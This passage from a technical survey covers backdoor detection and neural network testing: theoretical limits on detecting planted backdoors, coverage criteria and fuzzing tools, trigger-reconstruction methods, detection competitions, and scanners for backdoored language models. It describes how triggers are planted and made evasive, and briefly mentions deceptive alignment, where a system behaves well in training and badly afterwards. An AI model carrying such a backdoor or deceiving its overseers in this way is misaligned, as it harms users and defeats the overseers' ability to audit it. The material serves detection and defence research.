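where *c* stays between two positive constants and *d* is the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in *F* can give every possible combination of answers. It measures how rich the class is, and it also determines how many examples a learner needs. Leaving out the constant, if *d* is a million, the defender will nearly always win against a backdoor that changes one answer in a billion, but may do no better than a coin toss if it changes one in a million.

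The defender wins by learning the function again. The defender trains many new functions, each on a small random sample of the received function's answers, and takes a vote among them on the input in question. Most samples miss the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the vote usually gives the clean answer. If the result differs from the received function's answer, the defender flags the input.

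It follows that any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that changes very few answers must be at the end of a long series of questions, in either the original tree or the altered one. Ordinary inputs seldom get that far. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one input in a million leads to 30 or more questions. The defender can therefore count the questions and flag any input that needs unusually many.

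Efficient defence fails for general Boolean circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates about as expressive as neural networks. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled efficiently so that nobody can tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. The attacker can then change a circuit's answer on a single input and hide the change. An efficient defender does barely better than chance, even when given the trigger input. Christiano and colleagues left open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits.

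### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and credit it to Or Zamir.

They illustrate the method with a program that adds and subtracts modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, say 60. The user asks the program for 3 + 60, which is 63, and for 4 − 60, which is 44 modulo 100, then has it add 63 and 44 to get 7. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, so the user repeats the procedure with other random numbers and takes the most common result, without needing to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

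The paper extends this approach to learned models. The defender queries the model on random inputs that resemble ordinary data, where an accurate model is mostly right, and combines those answers instead of relying on the model's answer to a suspicious input. Smoothing, an earlier defence, averages the model's answers over small random changes to the suspicious input. The 2022 paper showed that smoothing can neutralise triggers smaller than the added noise, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger. An attacker can also corrupt the answers on all inputs near a chosen target. Spreading the queries over ordinary data avoids both problems.

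But combining the answers requires some knowledge of the task. Goldwasser and colleagues show that secure removal is impossible without some assumption about the data. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a yes-or-no function built mainly from a few simple patterns. Nobody knows a comparable rule for labelling photographs or answering a chatbot's users. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

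Under the guarantee, the cleaned model is accurate on average and gives essentially the same answers whether or not the original had a backdoor, but it may still be wrong on a particular input. Removal can protect a user from an attacker, but an auditor cannot learn from it how many flaws the model had.

### Flaws that nobody planted

A common objection is that a skilled adversary planted all these backdoors, while most flaws arise by accident. ARC is itself interested in accidental flaws, and studies backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly once it sees signs that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* concedes that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as its scrambled circuit.

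*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives this objection some mathematical support. Its theorem concerns attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The attacker labels the examples according to a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training on those examples produces a model that follows the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. Kaneko tested two such rules on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

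This makes training on examples less likely to create a cryptographic lock by accident. But the theorem assumes the defender already has a representative set of triggers, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw lacks. Kaneko states that the results apply to recovering the rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists.

ARC replies that a trained network can be hard to read without containing real cryptography. Researchers still struggle to work out how most networks reach their answers, and a harmful mechanism could be hidden in the same way. ARC also doubts that its own learning strategy would help against deceptive alignment, because training a new model could produce the same deception again, and the trigger would depend on the model's reasoning rather than on chance. It has more hope for using records of the training process and for defences that examine how a network computes an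 answer, as counting questions does for decision trees. Records alone would not expose the white-box backdoor of 2022, because its random numbers look genuine even when the company reveals them. The bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or verify how the company generated them.

The objection is therefore partly right, because nobody has proved that accidental flaws in ordinary trained networks are undetectable. But Bogdanov and colleagues show that unfindable failures can arise without an attacker. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector can certify that an arbitrary network is free of backdoors. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) use statistics to conclude that, except in very small problems, no detector can work universally without some knowledge of how the attacker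 operates. They add that detection can still succeed in specific settings. A scanner may well find a carelessly planted backdoor or a flaw left by ordinary training.

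## Tests guided by how much of the network they activate

A tester who can't prove a network correct has to run it on chosen inputs, and needs a way to see what those inputs left untested. For ordinary software, engineers use code coverage, which tracks the lines of a program that run during testing. If a line runs only when a user enters a negative number, and no test enters one, the tool reports that the line never ran. This shows the engineer what to test next, although running a line doesn't show that it is correct.

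Code coverage is almost useless for judging how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because nearly the same multiplications and additions run on every input. For most of the systems that Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested in *DeepXplore*, a single random input executed all of the code. They proposed counting the neurons that the tests activate instead. Different neurons tend to respond to different features, such as a nose or the colour red, so a neuron that no test activates may belong to a learned rule that the tests missed.

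### What the criteria count

To calculate neuron coverage, the tester first sets a threshold *t* above which a neuron counts as activated:

neuron coverage = neurons above t on at least one test / all neurons

The result depends heavily on the threshold *t*. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a six-neuron network with activations rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One input covers four neurons when *t* is 0, but only one when *t* is 0.75.

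With a low threshold, a few tests can reach nearly full coverage. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, cite an experiment in which 25 random images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, activated close to 100 per cent of the neurons in a digit classifier. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 on three other digit classifiers, and all 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 58 to 84 per cent of the neurons. A stricter threshold makes high coverage harder to reach, but nobody knows which threshold, if any, shows that a neuron's rule has been properly tested. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports failures on unusual inputs that were found only after neuron coverage had reached 100 per cent.

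Later criteria divide each neuron's behaviour more finely. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data and cuts that range into *k* equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = sections reached / (k × number of neurons)

If a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training and *k* is 5, tests that produce activations of 1, 3 and 9 reach three of its five sections. A related criterion, boundary coverage, counts the neurons that tests push outside their training range. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test.

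These criteria score each neuron separately, so they can miss failures that depend on a combination. Suppose a small network decides when a car should brake. It has four inputs, for a pedestrian, a cyclist, a red light and glare from the sun, and each input is 1 if the thing is present and −1 if it is absent. Four hidden ReLU neurons take one input each, so their activations *p*, *c*, *r* and *g* are 1 or 0. The output neuron computes

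s = p + c + r − g − 0.5

and the car brakes if *s* is positive. A tester tries three situations:

| Situation | p | c | r | g | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Brakes (correct) |
| Cyclist at a red light | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | Brakes (correct) |
| Empty road with glare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | Drives on (correct) |

Each hidden neuron is active in at least one test, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent. Each takes both its low and its high value, so k-multisection coverage with *k* = 2 is also 100 per cent. But a pedestrian in glare gives s = 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the car drives on.

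Testing every pattern of active and inactive neurons would expose this. That is easy with the 16 patterns here but impractical in a large network. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a criterion between these extremes. They adapted MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), which aviation guidance applies to the most critical flight software. For a rule such as "(A or B) and C", MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough for this rule, while testing every combination would take eight.

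In the network version, a neuron in one layer plays the part of the condition and a neuron in the next layer plays the part of the decision. Two inputs cover the pair under "sign-sign" coverage if:

- the first neuron is active on one input and inactive on the other,
- every other neuron in its layer stays as it was, and
- the second neuron also switches between active and inactive.

The score is the fraction of pairs in adjacent layers that the tests cover. Three related criteria replace one or both switches with a large change in value.

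The three braking tests cover none of the four pairs that link a hidden neuron to the output, because any two of the tests differ in more than one hidden neuron. To cover the pair that links the glare neuron to the output, the tester needs two situations that differ only in glare, with the car braking in just one of them. Glare changes whether the car brakes only when exactly one hazard is present, so the tester must run a case where the car fails to brake for a hazard in glare. A stronger criterion can therefore lead a tester to a failure that neuron coverage misses, provided the tester recognises it as a failure.

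Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small digit classifiers and reached sign-sign coverage of 87 to 100 per cent. Between 6 and 19 per cent of the test pairs were adversarial examples, meaning here two very similar images that the network labelled differently. But their method looked for the smallest change to an image that would cover each pair of neurons, which is also a good way to find adversarial examples. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that, in the field generally, the faults credited to high coverage more likely come from a search aimed at adversarial inputs.

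Surprise adequacy compares a test with the training data. Let a(x) be the list of activations that input *x* produces. One version estimates how densely the training examples' activations cluster around a(x), and defines

surprise(x) = −log(estimated density at a(x))

so an input is more surprising if few training examples produced similar activations. Another version uses distances:

surprise(x) = d₁ / d₂

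Here d₁ is the distance from a(x) to the nearest training example of the class the network predicts, and d₂ is the distance from that example to the nearest one of any other class. A pedestrian in glare would have a high surprise value if the training data contained few such scenes. To measure surprise coverage, testers divide the range of surprise values into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. Similar scores can flag unusual inputs after release, but here they help testers choose tests.

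### The fuzzing loop

Coverage can also guide the creation of new tests. In ordinary software, a fuzzer makes random changes to inputs and keeps the ones that reach new code, because further changes to these may reach deeper still. Odena and Goodfellow adapted the method to networks in a tool called TensorFuzz, which works as follows:

1. The tester supplies some valid inputs as seeds.
2. The tool picks an input from its collection, with a preference for recent additions.
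3. It mutates the input by adding noise to an image, or by adding, deleting or replacing a character in a text.
4. It runs the network and records the activations and the output.
5. If the output meets a condition that the tester has defined as a failure, the tool saves the input as a failure.
6. If the activations are new, the tool adds the input to the collection. It then returns to step 2.

Deciding what counts as "new" is difficult because almost every input produces a slightly different list of activations. Counting any difference would fill the collection with useless inputs. TensorFuzz compares each input's list with the most similar one already recorded and counts the input as new only if the distance between them exceeds a chosen limit. It often needs to track only the last layer or the one before it. This kind of coverage helps guide the search, but it has no total, so the tester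 can't calculate what percentage has been covered or how much is left.

In the first experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce an invalid number. No image in MNIST triggered the error. All ten TensorFuzz runs found an input that triggered it, while ten runs of random search, with 100,000 samples each, found none.

The second experiment compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, a common way to make networks smaller and faster. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz, allowed to change each pixel by at most 0.4 on the network's input scale, found a disagreement for about 70 per cent of its starting images. Random search with the same number of mutations found none. Perfect agreement on the test set therefore did not indicate how often the two would disagree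 on similar images.

These experiments are good evidence that a search guided by coverage can be more efficient than random mutation. They are weaker evidence about unknown kinds of failure, because the testers defined the failure in advance each time.

### Oracles without labels

Step 5 needs an oracle, but the mutated inputs have no labels. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) solve this in *DeepHunter* with metamorphic testing. DeepHunter shifts, scales, shears or rotates an image, or changes its contrast, brightness, blur or noise. It records a failure if the network then gives the image a different label. If a batch of mutated images raises coverage, DeepHunter adds the ones that passed to the collection.

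The oracle works only if the image keeps its meaning, and a long series of small changes can turn a clear photograph into noise. DeepHunter therefore allows only one shift, scaling, shear or rotation in the whole series, and it limits changes to pixel values. If the share of changed pixels is below a threshold, those pixels may change by any amount. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a set fraction of its range. DeepHunter measures these changes against the image after any such transformation, because even a small shift would look like a large change in a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original.

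These limits are only a rough substitute for human judgement. Altering a few pixels could change the meaning of a small digit, while a heavily altered photograph of a lorry may still clearly show one. The search produces false alarms if the limit is too loose and misses real failures if it is too strict.

DeepXplore instead uses differential testing, with other networks as the reference. Suppose networks A and B both label a photograph as a car. The tool gradually changes the photograph to increase

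P_A(car) − λ₁P_B(car) + λ₂aₙ

where P_A(car) and P_B(car) are the probabilities that the two networks give to "car", and aₙ is the activation of a neuron that no test has yet covered. The first two terms push the networks apart and the third raises coverage. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance these aims. Since every term changes smoothly with the pixels, the tool can calculate which changes will increase the total fastest. With more than two networks, it picks one at random to separate from the others.

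Pei and colleagues included neuron coverage because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same flaw in different forms. They tested 15 networks on tasks that included recognising objects, steering cars and detecting malware, and found thousands of inputs on which the networks disagreed. Their tool, DeepXplore, took about a second on average to find each failure on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a bend but steered right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

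### Whether higher coverage means more faults

DeepXplore shows that a search using coverage can find failures. A tester also needs to know that test sets with higher coverage find more failures before treating a high coverage score as evidence that few remain. Three studies looked for a correlation with coverage, and each measured something different.

To raise coverage, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard methods of creating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test sets containing more than 200,000 images. They used eight networks: four digit classifiers, two classifiers for CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes) and two versions of a network that steers a car. The smallest had 478 neurons and the largest 563,210. They measured defect detection by the attack's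 success rate.

Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and defect detection, while 33 showed a negative one. A negative correlation is understandable because the added term competes with the attack's objective of causing an error. The study is therefore good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about test sets assembled in other ways. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and say they are not claiming that neuron coverage is useless.

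Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks instead of test sets. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it on the results of each attack, which gave 100 networks in all. They estimated robustness instead of counting faults, mainly using the CLEVER score, which approximates how far an input must change before the network's answer changes.

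They used Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of networks:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a τ of −0.2 means that coverage and robustness rank 40 per cent of pairs the same way and 60 per cent in opposite ways. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ lay between −0.16 and −0.29. The only positive link found between any coverage criterion and robustness was weak, and it appeared on CIFAR-10 for a criterion that counts unusually high activations. Retraining that raised coverage did not reliably raise robustness either.

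Dong and colleagues measured these correlations by running the same standard test set on every network. The correlations show that a network isn't more robust merely because a fixed set of images activates more of it, but not whether a test set with higher coverage would find more faults in a given network.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) come closest to that question in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They used five network designs and ordinary images from four data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and SVHN (house numbers). They did not count every wrong answer as a separate fault.

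To estimate the number of faults, the researchers collected the images that a network misclassified and described each one by 512 visual features, its true label and the wrong label. They then used an algorithm to group similar cases and counted each group as one fault. Each network had between 85 and 187 groups. To check whether the groups had separate causes, they retrained two networks on 85 per cent of the images in one group at a time. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67 and 69 per cent of the held-out images in that group, but only 28 and 30 per cent of the images in other groups. The groups therefore seem to reflect partly separate causes, although repairing one often helps with others.

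For each network, they drew 60 random test sets of a given size, between 100 and 1,000 images, and correlated each set's score with the number of faults it hit. Comparing sets of equal size matters because larger sets tend to score higher and hit more faults. The table shows the lowest and highest rank correlations over five sizes for four combinations of network and data set: a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, two small networks on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST.

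| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 | 0.29 |
| k-multisection coverage | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Boundary coverage | −0.30 | 0.32 |
| Top-k coverage | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 | 0.39 |

With 60 test sets, chance alone gives a correlation beyond ±0.25 about one time in twenty, so most of the coverage results are hard to distinguish from chance. Surprise coverage also gave mixed results. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage does not correlate with faults. But the correlation for top-k coverage was never negative in these 20 results, so it may carry a little information about faults.

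Even this study measures recall only against failures that labelled images had already revealed. None of the three studies supports reading a coverage percentage as the share of faults found. Aghababaeyan's results are the most relevant because they concern natural images and distinct faults.

### Diversity and layer-wise coverage

Geometric diversity, the most consistent measure in the table, ignores the network under test. The tester uses another network to turn each image into a list of features, puts the lists in the rows of a matrix *V*, and calculates

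diversity = det(VVᵀ)

The determinant, det, is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two rows of unit length at an angle θ, it equals sin²θ. Two nearly identical images have an angle close to 0, so they score close to 0, while two images with unrelated features score close to 1.

This takes little computation and needs no access to the network's activations or answers. But a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in the ranks (0.39² ≈ 0.15). Diversity can help a tester choose which 400 images to label from a much larger collection, but the score doesn't measure how many faults remain.

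Another response is to keep looking inside the network but treat the neurons in a layer together. Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how the activations of neurons vary and how they vary with each other. For a layer with *m* neurons,

NLC = (1/m²) × the sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs of neurons i and j

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of their activations, and a neuron paired with itself contributes its variance. The score for the network is the sum over its layers. NLC needs no threshold, and in Yuan's experiments it outperformed earlier criteria.

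In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object mainly that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests. Yuan's remedy was to ignore any test that doesn't raise the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. In the opposite order, the score stays at 100. In Kim's experiments, the order of the tests could lower NLC by up to 10.42 per cent.

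NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop, and a single layer can dominate the total. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which better reflects how the neurons vary together, but they admit this would not fix the problems with order and the missing maximum. Neuron coverage avoids both problems by counting a fixed number of units, but its maximum can be trivial to reach.

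Kim and colleagues also question how researchers evaluate such criteria. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a set of adversarial examples should score higher than ordinary test images because it reveals more faults. Kim and colleagues reply that a set of only unusual cases may reveal many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. If they are right, coverage and fault detection are separate goals, and a weak correlation between them doesn't by itself make a coverage criterion worthless, though it does rule out using the score as a stand-in for recall. They think NLC may be more useful for comparing test sets and guiding automatic test generation than for deciding when a developer has tested enough.

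### Realistic inputs

Raising coverage can also produce failures that would never occur in use. Harel-Canada and colleagues used two automatic measures to score how natural their generated photographs looked. Higher neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with naturalness in only 1 of 64 results and a negative correlation in 44. In some cases, raising coverage pushed the networks' answers towards a few labels, so the tests exercised a narrower range of outputs.

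Testers usually deal with this by restricting the changes. DeepXplore can change the lighting in a photograph, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, it can add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but not remove any, so that the app still works. These rules make a failure easier to interpret, but they limit the search to changes somebody thought of. Pei and colleagues note that they had no good way to simulate complex effects such as shadows from other objects.

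Generative networks can produce a wider range of realistic changes. DeepRoad, for example, turns photographs of roads in clear weather into rainy or snowy ones and checks whether the steering changes. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, it found new faulty behaviour without using neuron coverage. A generative model can also compress images into the kind of cells that Byun and colleagues count, and Kim and colleagues report that a coverage score of this type correlates strongly with fault detection. But both approaches depend on what the generator has learned, so one trained without snowy roads is unlikely to produce them.

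How realistic test inputs need to be depends on the threat. If a system will process only ordinary photographs, a failure on a strange pattern of pixels may not matter. But an attacker can submit such a pattern on purpose, so security testers need to search beyond natural images.

### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and many of the criteria do not carry over easily to language models. Odena and Goodfellow point out that the MC/DC-style criteria treat ReLUs as a special case and have no obvious extension to transformer attention heads. Their distance-based coverage needs only a list of activations, so it can work with any network architecture.

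TensorFuzz and random search each ran for 24 hours on a small model that had learned to continue text from Shakespeare one character at a time. Both searched for opening texts that would lead the model to write any of ten forbidden words. TensorFuzz got the model to write six of the words, and random search got it to write one. Both also found openings that made the model repeat a word too often.

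The forbidden words gave the experiment an unusually clear oracle, because a program can check for a word without judging what the text means. But producing six of the ten words does not amount to a recall of 60 per cent, because nobody knew whether the model could produce the other four, or how many different flaws caused the six it did produce.

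## Experiments with planted triggers and planted error groups

To measure recall, experimenters plant the flaws themselves. They train some networks with a known flaw and some without it, run a detection method on both, and calculate

recall = flawed networks flagged / all flawed networks

false-alarm rate = clean networks flagged / all clean networks

Both figures matter, because a detector that flags every network has a recall of 100 per cent. A "clean" network is one in which nobody planted anything. It still has any flaws that ordinary training left in it, and an alarm about one of those counts as false.

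Many detectors give each network a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It ranges from 50 per cent for guessing to 100 per cent for perfect separation. A high AUROC shows that some threshold would separate the two groups well, but a tester with a single network still needs to know what that threshold is.

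Some experimenters plant a backdoor, or trojan, so that a trigger such as a sticker changes the network's answer. Others plant an error group, a set of inputs that share some feature and that a classifier gets wrong much more often than other inputs. Photographs of elephants with people could form such a group.

### Reconstructing a trigger

To plant a typical backdoor in a network that classifies digits, an experimenter stamps a small white square on some of the training images, changes their labels to "4", and trains the network as usual. The network learns to classify ordinary digits correctly but to output "4" whenever the square is present, so testing it on ordinary images doesn't reveal the backdoor.

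*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats the trigger as a shortcut. Making a network read every image as a "4" normally takes large changes to the images, but in the backdoored network, changing a few pixels is enough. The tester needs the network and some correctly labelled images, but doesn't need to know the trigger or its target class.

For each class *t*, the tool looks for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image *x*:

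x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The tool then adjusts *m* and Δ to minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. The first term is small when the network *f* assigns the altered images to class *t*, and the second grows with the total size of the mask. The tool varies λ during the search to keep the mask small while still flipping more than 99 per cent of the images.

After repeating this for every class, the tester has one mask size per class and looks for an unusually small one:

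anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Suppose a network has seven classes with mask sizes of 20, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 95 and the MAD is 10, so the class with the smallest mask has an index of 75/14.8, or about 5. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

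Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on clean versions of them. Every backdoored network had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. Neural Cleanse also flagged classes that nobody had attacked, including 23 in a backdoored network that recognised 1,283 people and 1 in another face recogniser. Wang and colleagues argue that flagging these classes is still useful, because they are easier to attack than the rest.

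The tool may also find something other than the planted trigger. In two of the face recognisers, the reconstructed patterns were in a different place from the original triggers and were only 9 and 16 per cent of their size, yet they worked at least as well. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports near-perfect "triggers" for classes that nobody had poisoned. One of them, on CIFAR-10, looked like an aeroplane and made the network output "aeroplane". The search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real trigger.

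Neural Cleanse can find an unknown trigger, but only if it is a small pattern that makes the network assign images of every other class to one target class. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this type fail when the trigger is a change of style across the whole image.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Six networks are too few to give a reliable recall figure. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained 8,000 networks for a 2022 competition, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). To make the backdoors harder to find, they started from clean networks and penalised changes that would make the backdoored network look different from a clean one. They also trained the networks to ignore patterns that merely resembled the trigger.

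The detection task used 3,000 image classifiers, half of them backdoored. Teams received examples labelled as clean or backdoored and had to decide whether other networks from the same collection were backdoored. In separate tasks, they had to name the class that a backdoor made the network predict and mark the position of its trigger. The table compares the winners with Neural Cleanse, the best existing method on each of these tasks.

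| Task | Measure | Neural Cleanse | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a backdoor | AUROC | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect evasive backdoors (final round) | AUROC | 60.3 | 100 |

For most types of network in the competition, the winning team calculated simple statistics of the weights in each layer and trained a small model to tell which statistics indicated a backdoor. Their detector did not look for triggers. A winner of the final round trained a larger model directly on the weights. These methods were extremely accurate at detecting that somebody had tampered with a network, but they did not show what the tampering did. The best method for locating triggers worked differently and was far from perfect.

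They also relied on having many labelled networks built the same way as the suspect network. A company that buys one network from a supplier usually has no such collection. Most winning teams used different methods for different types of network, so their scores do not measure the performance of a single general-purpose scanner.

The final round shows that a clean scan can be weak evidence that a network has no backdoor. Other teams had competed to build backdoors that existing detectors would miss, and the organisers used one of their methods to train 1,000 new networks. Two older detectors scored 49.8 and 49.0 on these, no better than guessing, while two teams separated the same networks perfectly. The weights therefore contained evidence that the older detectors could not use. Cryptographic backdoors may leave no usable evidence.

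### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a longer test of the same kind in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Teams submitted their detectors as software, which government testers ran without internet access on networks the teams had never seen. This kept the teams from examining the test networks by hand or adjusting a detector to suit them.

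The programme had at least 13 rounds and scored detectors by AUROC and cross-entropy. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) explains that cross-entropy also measures whether a detector's stated probabilities are right. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that always answers "50 per cent" scores about 0.693. An early baseline, described in *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021), removed parts of each network to look for signs of a backdoor. It correctly classified about 70 per cent of the networks in the first round and 82 per cent in the second, with 2,104 networks in total.

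Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when the tester had reference networks for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger reconstruction needed much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Detectors also transferred poorly between fields, and moving from images to text took substantial new work. A recall figure from one type of network is therefore weak evidence about recall on another.

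### Whether people can recognise the trigger

An alarm is more useful if somebody can work out what causes the failure. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether interpretability tools, which help people understand a network's behaviour, make this possible. They planted 12 backdoors in a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Four were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley face; four by a style, such as the texture of jelly beans; and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork.

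Casper and colleagues first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. On images that contained a patch trigger, most of these tools did not reliably beat a simple program that highlights edges. The researchers then tested nine tools that don't need an example of the trigger and instead generate images or patches likely to produce a given wrong answer.

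For each backdoor, participants saw a tool's images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Of the 1,000 participants, 100 were assigned to each tool and 100 saw the images from all nine. No single tool helped participants choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. Combining the tools gave the best result, but not by a statistically significant margin.

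A real audit would be harder than this experiment, in which the tools were set to investigate a known wrong answer and the participants had to identify the trigger from eight options. In a follow-up competition, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the organisers asked teams to find the secret triggers for four new backdoors by any means, without a list of options. They describe planted backdoors as a basic sanity check for such tools.

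### Scanning language models

Neural Cleanse is hard to apply to language models because they have no short list of classes to check, and their triggers are made of separate tokens, which a tool can't adjust as smoothly as pixels. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

In a 2023 challenge, teams had to identify 1,000 triggers in one language model, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026). *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that teams found it much easier to produce text that brought out the target outputs than to recover the planted triggers. A tester who finds a working trigger may therefore not have found the one the attacker uses.

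Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
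2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings of characters that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each candidate string before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs sharply from what it writes without the string.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models.

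The method depends on the model repeating its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Two studies from November 2026 examine the weights instead. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how further training had changed another model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85 per cent) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2 per cent). In all 40 cases it correctly described the planted change, which replaced a web host with an invalid one. But the summary did not show whether a change was wanted, and when the reading model's instructions said that this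 replacement was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47.

When backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose someone scans 100,000 updates, 100 of which have backdoors, and the same rates apply. The scanner would flag 85 of the backdoored updates and about 2,185 clean ones, so about 1 alarm in 27 would be real.

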